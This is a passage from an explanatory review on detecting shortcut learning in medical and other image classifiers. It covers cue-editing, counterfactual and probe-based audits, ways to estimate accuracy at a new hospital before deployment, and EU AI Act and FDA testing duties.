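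Edits can also suggest that a classifier relies on a cue when it doesn't. Covering the cue with a black rectangle may change the output only because the training images contained no such rectangles, so it is better to fill the space with the same region from another image. An edit may also change the core feature by accident, as when RoentMod enlarged the heart while adding other diseases.

A cue that predicts the label in training does not always affect the model. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained five audio classifiers on target sounds that always came with a second sound. Four did worse when the second sound was missing. The classifier for liquids, trained with women's voices in the background, fell from 85% to 58%. The one for dogs, trained with clock sounds, did about equally well without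 them.

A generative model can also choose the edit, so the auditor doesn't have to name a cue in advance. The model produces a counterfactual image by making a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's decision. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) illustrates this with a smile classifier trained on faces with a watermark, which was usually bolder on smiling faces. In one counterfactual the person's mouth became a smile, while in another the mouth stayed the same and the watermark became bolder. The second change suggests that the classifier relied on the watermark.

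An expert can then label each counterfactual. Feedback accuracy is the share in which the true class changed. If the classifier switches its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" on 100 edited faces and the expert sees a smile in 30, the feedback accuracy is 30%, and the classifier is often responding to something other than a smile. The method depends on the generator. A poor generator may reverse the classifier's decision by adding noise that means nothing to a person. A generator trained on the same biased images may also change the cue and the core feature together, so the image doesn't show which one changed the decision.

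### Information that a network holds but may not use

Auditors usually use a linear probe to check whether a network holds information about a patient's hospital, sex or race. They freeze the trained network and train a simple classifier to predict the attribute from the network's internal features. If the probe succeeds, the network holds that information but may not use it to make diagnoses.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a test that goes further. They varied how strongly a network encoded an attribute and measured whether its errors changed as a result. For age, the test works as follows:

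1. Add a second output to the disease network that predicts the patient's age from the same features.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features hold more information about age, and a negative one makes them hold less.
3. Train networks with 25 different factors, five times each, for a total of 125.
4. Use a probe to measure how many years off each network's age predictions are.
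5. Measure how much each network's error rates vary with age, and check whether this variation is related to the result of step 4.

For step 5, they fitted one curve to the detection rate among sick patients and another to the false alarm rate among healthy ones, with age as the only predictor. Their unfairness score is

s = (|b₁| + |b₂|)/2,

where b₁ and b₂ are the slopes of the two curves. When rates are low, they change by a factor of about e^(10s) per decade of age, so a score of 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10.5% per decade.

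Brown and colleagues tested networks that detect fluid around the lungs in the NIH X-rays. Patients with fluid were on average about three years older than those without. The researchers also selected images to make one training set with a larger age gap and another with almost none. A negative correlation in the table means that networks that encoded less information about age tended to be fairer, which is the sign of a shortcut.

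| Training data | Age gap | AUC | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Larger gap | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | almost none | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The test found a weak shortcut in the original data, a strong one where the researchers had strengthened the link, and none where they had removed it. The AUC was highest for the data with the strongest shortcut, so the researchers could not have detected the shortcut from the AUC alone.

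The same experiment shows that a probe reveals little on its own. Among networks whose age predictions were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average unfairness score was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on data with the larger age gap. Both groups encoded age about equally well, but error rates varied with age about 24 times as much in the second group.

Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut based on race in networks that detect an enlarged heart. The more information a network held about whether a patient was Black or white, the less equally it tended to treat the two groups (correlation 0.47). Some of the networks were fairer than the original network and just as accurate.

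A classifier for skin conditions gave a different result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its error rates for acne varied greatly with age. Yet changing how strongly it encoded age did not significantly affect this variation. The researchers concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause, and suggested that acne may look different in older patients or that their labels may be less accurate. This result is not conclusive, because the correlation of −0.18 (p = 0.07) was only slightly weaker than the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the X-rays.

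The test doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does, and its results can be misleading if the factors barely change the encoding or if some age groups are too small to measure. It also requires training many networks. An auditor could replace age with hospital and compare error rates between hospitals.

### Dividing up what a layer represents

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem without retraining the model. The paper points out that a probe can find an attribute only because it correlates with the diagnosis in the images used for the audit. A network that recognizes melanoma (a skin cancer) by its proper signs will seem to encode a ruler if most of the melanoma photographs in the audit contain one.

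The method analyzes all the recorded attributes and the correct label together to find the main patterns that these variables share with a layer of the network. It then divides the variation in each pattern among the variables. The variable most strongly tied to a pattern is credited with all the variation it can explain, and each of the others is credited only with what it adds. The shares and an unexplained remainder add up to 100%.

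For example, suppose that the correct label alone explains 60% of the variation in a layer, the ruler alone explains 40%, and the two together explain 62%. A probe would show a strong sign of the ruler, but ICON attributes 60% of the variation to the label and 2% to the ruler, and leaves 38% unexplained.

To test the method, Rane and colleagues inserted a picture of a microscope lens into photographs of skin. They trained ten networks with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, and audited all ten on the same images. In the final output, ICON's score for the lens rose from about 0% to 43% of the total for all artifacts and diagnoses. They also audited the network that had never trained on the lens, using sets of images in which the lens was increasingly common in melanoma. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the probe's score rose as high as 12%.

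Comparing layers helps to distinguish a cue that a network uses from one it only encodes. Both a clean network and an affected one represented the lens in their early layers, since it was visible in the images. The clean network discarded this information in later layers, while the affected one kept it through to its output.

Rane and colleagues then audited a network that tried to identify binge drinkers from brain scans and was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex and almost none of it to drinking. The network's accuracy fell to 53.3% after retraining on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated. This drop supports ICON's attribution, although part of it could be due to the balanced dataset being smaller.

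The rule for dividing shared variation reduces false alarms, but it could hide a real shortcut. If the cue and the label agree in nearly every image used for the audit, the rule may attribute variation caused by the cue to the label. The researchers tested ICON's sensitivity on images in which only 10% of the melanomas had the lens, so the lens and melanoma were easy to tell apart. An auditor should therefore include images in which the cue and the label disagree, such as those of healthy patients from the hospital with the most disease.

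ICON needs only a few hundred images with recorded attributes. But it assumes that the network represents attributes linearly, and it can't identify a cue that nobody recorded. A large unexplained share may mean that such a cue exists or that the linear assumption is wrong.

### Heat maps and unknown cues

Developers often look for unknown cues with heat maps, such as the saliency maps that highlighted side markers in the COVID-19 X-rays. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted artifacts in training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation would expose the artifact to someone who didn't know what it was: heat maps, measures of a model's response to chosen concepts, and lists of the training images that had most influenced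 a prediction.

All three were ineffective, especially for artifacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heat map can show that a region mattered but not which of its properties did. Heat maps also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artifact when it did not. They are therefore better for suggesting cues to test than for establishing whether a model relies on them.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It evaluates explanations by comparing those from models that have learned a cue with those from models that have not. An auditor with a single model usually cannot make that comparison.

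Looking at heat maps one at a time also makes it easy to miss a cue that appears in few images. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) makes a heat map for every image and groups similar maps so a person can inspect each group. In a colored version of a handwritten-digit dataset, for example, SpRAy separated the zeros that a network recognized by color from those it recognized by shape.

Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked reliably only for a simple cue. They used small datasets in which the cue and the label were strongly linked, and tried to identify the images where the two disagreed. SpRAy found nearly all of these images when the task was to classify a small square by its brightness and the cue was the brightness of the background. When the cue was the watermark, SpRAy put 30 images into the group of unsmiling faces with a bold mark, but only 20% of them belonged there. When the cue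 was a person's gender, it produced no usable groups.

Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand from plots of the results. They knew which cue they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups.

SpRAy missed the larger problem in a set of tissue slides from two hospitals, which was the difference in color between the hospitals' slides. It instead picked out a few images with a black bar across them. All of these images happened to show healthy tissue, so the bar had become a second cue and may have been a real problem too.

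### Concept directions and recurring regions

Two methods from 2026 look for patterns across many images. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's mistakes to find possible cues. The method cuts patches from the images that the model assigns to a class and breaks down the model's responses to these patches into about ten recurring concepts, such as feathers or open water. Then, for each misclassified image, it calculates how the model's internal features would have to change to correct the answer.

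If a model relies on water to recognize waterbirds, correcting its prediction for a waterbird it missed tends to add the water concept, and correcting its prediction for a landbird it misclassified as a waterbird tends to remove that concept. A concept's score is the average of how often corrections add it in the first case and how often they remove it in the second. If corrections add water for 70% of the missed waterbirds and remove it for 60% of the misclassified landbirds, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as a possible cue.

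On the Waterbirds images, the high-scoring concepts mostly showed background. Suppressing them inside the model, without retraining it, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points. On the celebrity photographs, the concepts only weakly matched the known cue, gender. Suppressing them still raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 points, so the model may have relied on simpler details related to gender.

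The method needs no labels for the cue, but it needs mistakes to analyze. There will be few mistakes if the cue agrees with the label in nearly all of the available images. A person also has to look at the patches for each concept and decide whether that concept belongs to the object.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for mapping where in an image a shortcut appears. The method compares heat maps from three models: the one under audit, one trained to predict an attribute such as sex, and a reference model trained for the original task on data balanced for that attribute. A region counts as part of the shortcut if the heat maps of the audited model and the attribute model are similar there in a way that the reference model's heat map doesn't account for. The method then groups images with similar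 shortcut maps.

In five datasets, including chest X-rays and tissue slides, the groups showed that one model can have several shortcut patterns, each in different images. An average over the whole dataset would have hidden the differences between these patterns. Some groups also had much higher error rates than others, so an auditor can check those first.

The auditor must already know which attribute to examine, so the method can show where a suspected cue appears but can't discover an unknown one. The maps also need careful reading, since a region can get a high score from unusually low attention in both models.

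### Scarce data and a strong cue

Finding a cue is most useful if developers can then correct the model, and most corrections require labels for the cue. Delzer and Bender compared five corrections under difficult conditions. All but one of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the versions shown in the table, the cue agreed with the label 98% of the time, so each group of images that broke the pattern had only eight training images and two validation images. The remaining dataset was a real collection of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's size was a misleading cue to its stage of development.

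The uncorrected network for tissue slides was 99% accurate on the validation images but 55.3% accurate on a test set with equal numbers from every group, so the validation scores did not reveal the problem. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and cue. The researchers supplied the true value of the cue in each image to every method except the last.

| Task (cue) | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group-weighted | Cue direction removed | Cue direction penalized | Counterfactuals added |
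|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle stage (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

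Two of these methods first find the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the cue. One removes that direction from every image's features, and the other trains the network to respond less to it. The last method creates counterfactual images, has an expert label them, and adds to the training data the ones in which only the cue changed.

Adding counterfactuals gave the best result in six of nine comparisons, including four that the table leaves out. But it did not help on a version of the tissue task in which the cue was unbalanced in only one class. Retraining the last layer on that version raised accuracy from 75.4% to 81.8%. The comparison also favored counterfactuals because the "expert" was a network trained on unbiased data, which a developer with a biased dataset would not have. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it reused the original training images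 instead of new ones. Bender also helped develop the counterfactual method.

The corrections usually worked less well when the cue labels came from SpRAy. With these labels, penalizing the cue direction on the follicle images gave 68.8% accuracy, lower than with no correction. Even with true labels, the researchers had to choose settings using as few as two validation images from a group, where one mistake changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. If data are this scarce, an auditor may gain more from finding a few dozen images that break the pattern than from trying another correction.

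### An example audit

Suppose Hospital A has trained a network to detect broken wrists in X-rays, and Hospital B wants to use it. Hospital A took 5,000 of the training images in its emergency department, where 40% of patients had a fracture, and 5,000 in its outpatient clinic, where 5% did. The two departments have different scanners, and Hospital B's only scanner is the same model as the clinic's. The results below are invented.

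1. **Tabulate the labels.** The emergency scanner produced 2,000 of the 2,250 images with fractures (89%) and 3,000 of the 7,750 without (39%). The scanner alone therefore predicts a fracture with an AUC of 0.5 + (0.89 − 0.39)/2 = 0.75.
2. **Name the source.** With the wrist covered, a small network identifies the scanner in 98% of new images. The cue is both useful and easy to recognize.
3. **Compare errors by group.** The fracture network detects 93% of the fractures from the emergency department and 62% of those from the clinic. It may be relying on the scanner, but fractures at the clinic may also be smaller or partly healed.
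4. **Edit the cue.** The auditor takes the raw data for 300 emergency X-rays with fractures and processes them with the clinic scanner's software. The network's detection rate falls from 93% to 71%. Radiologists detect about 95% in both versions, so the fractures are still visible. The network relies on the scanner's image style and would probably miss many fractures at Hospital B.
5. **Correct and repeat.** The developers retrain the network, weighting the images so that fractures are equally common on both scanners. In a repeat of step 4, its detection rate falls only from 90% to 88%.
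6. **Look for other cues.** A radiologist reviews the remaining errors with heat maps and counterfactual images, and notices that most of the missed fractures are in patients without a splint. The auditor adds and removes splints in test images and finds that the network relies on them too. Hospital B takes its X-rays before applying a splint, so the developers collect more images without one and retrain again.
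7. **Test at Hospital B.** Radiologists label new images from Hospital B before anyone uses the network on patients. With 100 fractures, a detection rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is enough to reveal a drop as large as the one in step 4.

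## Estimating accuracy in a new environment before use

After correcting for the cues an audit has found, a developer still needs to know how accurate a classifier will be at a new hospital or in a new country. How well the developer can estimate this depends on whether they have only the training images or also have unlabeled images or a small labeled sample from the new environment.

### With only the training data

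In leave-one-environment-out validation, a developer with images from five hospitals trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this for each hospital. This works like the site-preserving split for tissue slides, but with only one environment in each fold. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) presents a testbed of seven datasets that each cover several environments. On these datasets, carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best methods designed to carry over to new environments.

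The validation fails when all the training environments share a cue. In the earlier example, the core feature is right in 85% of images everywhere. If the cue is right in 95%, 92% and 90% of images at three equally large hospitals, a model trained on any two of them follows the cue and scores 95%, 92% or 90% on the one left out. At a new hospital where the cue is right in only 10% of images, that model would score 10%. A model that used only the core feature would score 85% at all four hospitals, but it would rank lower in the validation.

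Adding a fourth training hospital where the cue is right 10% of the time would reveal the problem, because a model trained on the other three is only 10% accurate there. But that figure underestimates the accuracy of the final model, which is trained on all four. The cue is right only 72% of the time across the four hospitals, so the final model would use the core feature instead and be 85% accurate.

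*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a similar pattern for handwritten digits whose color helped predict the label. Existing training methods did well in two environments where color and label were linked in the same direction and badly in a third where the link was reversed. Adding another environment with the usual link left a large gap between the worst and typical scores, while adding one with a reversed link made the gap much smaller. More hospitals therefore help only if the link between the cue and the label is different at some of them.

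In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (October 2026), Monin instead looked for warning signs during training. Monin trained small networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a colored pixel in the corner of each training image that always matched the label. In many runs, accuracy on images without the pixel at first kept pace with accuracy on the training distribution, then fell behind. Monin defined degradation as a gap of more than 5 percentage points that persisted for most of the next 90 training steps.

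A simple logistic regression was then trained to predict whether degradation would begin within 200 steps. Its inputs were nine quantities from the training run, including the loss, the size of the gradients and the network's confidence. It used each quantity's current value and its average, spread and slope over the last 100 steps. Its predictions were right 74% of the time on runs it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing or for a predictor that used only how long training had lasted. In runs that never degraded, it raised a false alarm at about 3% of the points tested, compared with 75% to 82% for a version that used only the current values.

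The signal partly carried over to a different type of network. Accuracy there fell to 58% with all nine quantities but was 65% with only the measures of confidence and entropy (how evenly a network spreads its probability over the labels).

A hospital could not yet use this method. The predictor forecasts from training data alone, but Monin needed images without the pixel to find out which earlier runs had degraded. A developer who had such images for a real cue could test the network on them directly. Monin also left out runs that degraded early, and every run had the same perfect cue. The predictor forecasts only whether a gap will open and does not estimate how accurate the network will be in a particular place.

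### Testing unlabeled images for a shift

A hospital usually has many images from its own scanner before anyone labels them for a new classifier. A two-sample test checks whether these images differ from the training images by more than chance would explain. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several versions and got the best overall results by comparing the classifier's outputs on the two sets. For each class, their test finds the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions of predicted probability. Running one test per class makes a false alarm more likely, so they divided the significance level by the number of classes. With ten classes and a level of 0.05, they would report a difference only if at least one test gave a p-value below 0.005.

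They tried this on sets of small images, which they changed by, for example, adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. Across all the changes, the test detected a shift an average of 19% of the time with 10 new images, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. It detected large shifts about half the time with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect small shifts as often.

A detected shift may be harmless. The test found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of a standard digit collection. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. In another collection, the training images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other, and the classifier still performed well.

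The test can also miss a harmful shift. Suppose a classifier predicts disease whenever it finds a certain side marker, and half of the X-rays at each of two hospitals have that marker. The classifier's outputs then have the same distribution at both hospitals. If the marker accompanies disease only at the first hospital, the classifier is less accurate at the second, but the test doesn't detect the change.

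### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, developed a way to estimate the accuracy itself, called average thresholded confidence. It has two steps:

- Choose a threshold t so that the share of home validation images with confidence below t equals the error rate on those images.
- Predict that the error rate in the new environment will equal the share of new images with confidence below t.

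Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images from its original hospital wrong, and exactly 100 of the 1,000 have confidence below 0.72. The threshold is then 0.72. If 240 of 1,000 unlabeled images from a new hospital fall below it, the predicted error rate is 24% and the predicted accuracy is 76%. The method assumes that the number of low-confidence images rises and falls with the number of errors, even if the low-confidence images aren't the ones the classifier gets wrong.

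On the satellite images in FMoW, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Averaging the classifier's confidence gave estimates that were off by 12.8 points, even after the researchers had adjusted the confidence to match accuracy in the original environment. The method did worse when the new images showed varieties of a class that were missing from training, with average errors of 7 to 18 points across four datasets. A baggage or household-object classifier could have the same problem when designs differ between countries.

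The method fails when a cue makes the classifier confidently wrong. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 new images show sick patients without the marker that accompanied disease in the original environment, and the classifier calls them all healthy with 95% confidence, so none falls below the 0.72 threshold. If the other 700 images resemble those from the original environment, about 70 fall below the threshold and about 70 are wrong. The predicted error rate is then 7%, lower than the 10% in the original environment, while the true rate is 37%.

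Not every misleading cue has this effect. Garg and colleagues proved that the method's estimates stay accurate in a simple model with a spurious cue, however much the link between the cue and the label changes. In that model, the classifier is less confident when an image's cue and core feature disagree than when they agree, so low-confidence images become more common as the cue becomes less reliable. The proof assumes that the core feature is as clear in the new environment as in the original one. If signs of disease became fainter, for instance, the method could overestimate accuracy.

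Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can determine accuracy using only labeled images from the original environment and unlabeled images from the new one, without some assumption about how the environments differ. The same unlabeled X-rays, for example, could come from a hospital where the marker still accompanies disease or from one where it doesn't.

### Accuracy on the line and agreement between models

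Another approach uses many models instead of one. The researchers behind *Accuracy on the Line* trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy at home against its accuracy in a new environment. They rescaled both with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. On several datasets, the points lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(home accuracy) + b.

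The line relating models' home accuracy to their accuracy in the new environment explained 98% of the variation between models on FMoW. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not away from it. Where this pattern holds, the model with the best home accuracy is also likely to be the best in the new environment, although it usually loses some accuracy there.

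Tissue slides were an exception, as models that were 95% accurate on Camelyon17 slides from familiar hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Making strong random changes to the training images reduced this variation but did not eliminate it.

Finding the line normally requires labels from the new environment. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this by using agreement, the share of images to which two models give the same label. When accuracy follows a line, agreement between neural networks follows nearly the same line. Their method works as follows:

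1. Run several networks on home images and on unlabeled images from the new environment. Saved versions of one network from different stages of training can also work.
2. For each pair of networks, calculate agreement in both environments.
3. Fit a line to the rescaled agreement figures, and check that the points lie close to it.
4. Put each network's home accuracy into the equation of that line to predict its accuracy in the new environment.

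For FMoW, the agreement line had a = 0.954 and b = −0.121. The satellite network that was 59.7% accurate on the older images would therefore have a predicted accuracy of 54.5% on the newer ones. Its actual accuracy was 53.0%.

Baek and colleagues compared a refined version of this method with thresholded confidence. The last column shows how much of the variation in agreement the line explained.

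| Dataset | Average error, confidence | Average error, agreement | Fit of agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 1.5 points | 1.3 points | 99.5% |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 12.1 points | 5.0 points | 42% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 11.9 points | 5.5 points | 23% |

A poor fit suggests that the estimate is unreliable, and developers can check the fit without labels. Thresholded confidence has no such check. But a good fit doesn't rule out a misleading cue, because networks that all learned the same cue can agree while making the same mistakes.

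### How the estimates cope with strong cues

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimation methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It used correlation to measure how well each method ranked the models by true accuracy in the new environment. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means the method tended to favor the worse models.

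| New images | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs with new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Newer satellite images (FMoW) | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| New camera-trap sites (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Blond men (celebrity photographs) | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Waterbirds on land (Waterbirds) | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-rays of sick women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 |

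Each of the last three rows uses the group that breaks a known link between a cue and the label, or that models tend to get wrong for other reasons. Both methods did poorly on all three. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models were overconfident, since ordinary training produces networks that confidently label blond men as not blond.

These three test sets are also unusual because every image in each has the same true label. To check whether this caused the failures, the researchers tested one category at a time from a collection of photographs and drawings without a strong cue. The correlations for thresholded confidence stayed between 0.74 and 0.88, so having a single label does not seem to be the cause.

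New backgrounds caused no such problem in NICO++. Yu and colleagues think this is because the backgrounds changed but the relationship between images and labels changed little. New backgrounds therefore threaten these estimates much less than a break in the correlation between background and label.

Strong cues can also make accuracy elsewhere fall as home accuracy rises, as they seemed to do for Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks at Indiana. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the same inverse relationship in several other datasets. They point out that in such cases, researchers who choose models by home accuracy will miss the models that work best elsewhere, and may never notice the inverse relationship.

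A misleading cue alone does not always make accuracy in the new environment fall as home accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which the region helped predict the label. When the training labels were correct, accuracy in the home and new environments rose together. When the researchers corrupted each training label with 50% probability and the networks memorized all the labels, networks with higher home accuracy had lower accuracy in the new environment. When training stopped before the networks had memorized the labels, the relationship was positive again, but weaker.

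Results were similar on colored digits, where the new images weakened the link between color and label instead of reversing it. That may be why the cue alone was not enough. Real datasets rarely have so many wrong labels, but chest X-ray collections labeled by software contain errors that a large network could memorize.

### Benchmarks where the line holds

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy on the line is common because of flaws in the benchmarks, not because misleading cues do little harm in practice. They derived the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a spurious cue, and showed that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined showed the line.

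A benchmark can fail to reveal that a classifier relies on a contextual cue if the cue remains useful in the new environment. Suppose the cue indicates the correct label in 95% of images from the original environment and 90% from the new one, while the core feature does so in 85% of images from both. A model that follows the cue would score higher in both environments than one that follows the core feature, so a developer choosing by benchmark score would select it, even though it misclassifies every image in which the cue is misleading.

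On FMoW, methods designed to resist misleading cues did no better than ordinary training. This is weak evidence about how the methods would perform against a cue that had stopped working, because models' accuracy on FMoW's newer images still follows a linear trend with their accuracy on the original ones. The benchmark is still useful for estimating ordinary accuracy on newer satellite images. The lack of a linear trend on Camelyon17 does not prove that models rely on a cue, since the variation could also come from how different networks handle unfamiliar stains.

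Average accuracy over a whole test set can hide groups of images on which models with higher accuracy in the original environment do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in widely used benchmarks and found some that contained more than half of the images from the new environment.

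A search for reversals could also turn up images that are hard to classify or that fit the pattern by chance. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated the images that models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing difficulty with a misleading cue. They also report that the images in each group had recognizable content in common, which would be less likely by chance. But a developer would still have to edit or remove the suspected cue to confirm that it caused the errors.

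### With a small labeled sample

Labeling a random sample of images from the new environment avoids assumptions about cues or confidence. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n independent images is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a classifier with 80% accuracy, a sample of 100 labeled images gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Halving the margin to about 4 points takes four times as many labeled images, or 400.

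In the marker example above, thresholded confidence predicted 93% accuracy, but the true figure was 63%. Testing the classifier on even 100 images would expose this failure, because the measured accuracy would usually be within about 9 points of the true figure, far below the prediction.

Rare exceptions to a cue are much harder to study. If 5% of images are exceptions, a random sample of 100 contains about five. A classifier that got all five wrong would lose only 5 points of overall accuracy, less than the sample's margin of error. The hospital would need to label about 2,000 images to get 100 exceptions, and if accuracy on those were near 80%, the margin of error would again be about 8 points.

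If an audit has already identified the cue, experts can label fewer images. When the hospital's records list the scanner and a provisional diagnosis, staff can pick out likely exceptions to the usual link between the two and have experts label only those. The results apply only to that group and need reweighting before they can give an overall accuracy.

When nobody knows what the misleading cue is, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training another classifier to distinguish home images from new ones, then labeling the images it most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, labeling 100 to 1,000 times fewer images than the sample contained still gave a good approximation of accuracy. But the most unusual images are not necessarily the ones in which the cue misleads. For example, a classifier trained only to separate the two hospitals may not single out an image of a sick patient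 without the usual marker.

The margins above also assume that each image adds independent information, which is not true of many tiles from the same slide or many frames from the same camera. If n images come in groups of m, and correctness has a correlation of ρ within each group, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. With 400 tiles from ten slides and a correlation of 0.1, that is only about 82, and the margin at 80% accuracy is about 9 points instead of 4. Adding slides would help much more than adding tiles.

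### Legal testing duties

Article 10(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Under Article 42, the law presumes that a system meets this requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy for each site or a number of images to test. It exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a vehicle detector built only for an army.

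The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties in the high-risk uses it lists, such as some policing and border-control systems. For AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices, the date was August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Under either timetable, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026.

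In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and conditions of use, and reporting performance for subgroups as well as overall. FDA guidance is not binding, even in its final form. Neither the draft nor Article 10(4) requires a manufacturer to test a classifier at every hospital that buys it, so a hospital that wants a local estimate may have to collect and label the images itself.
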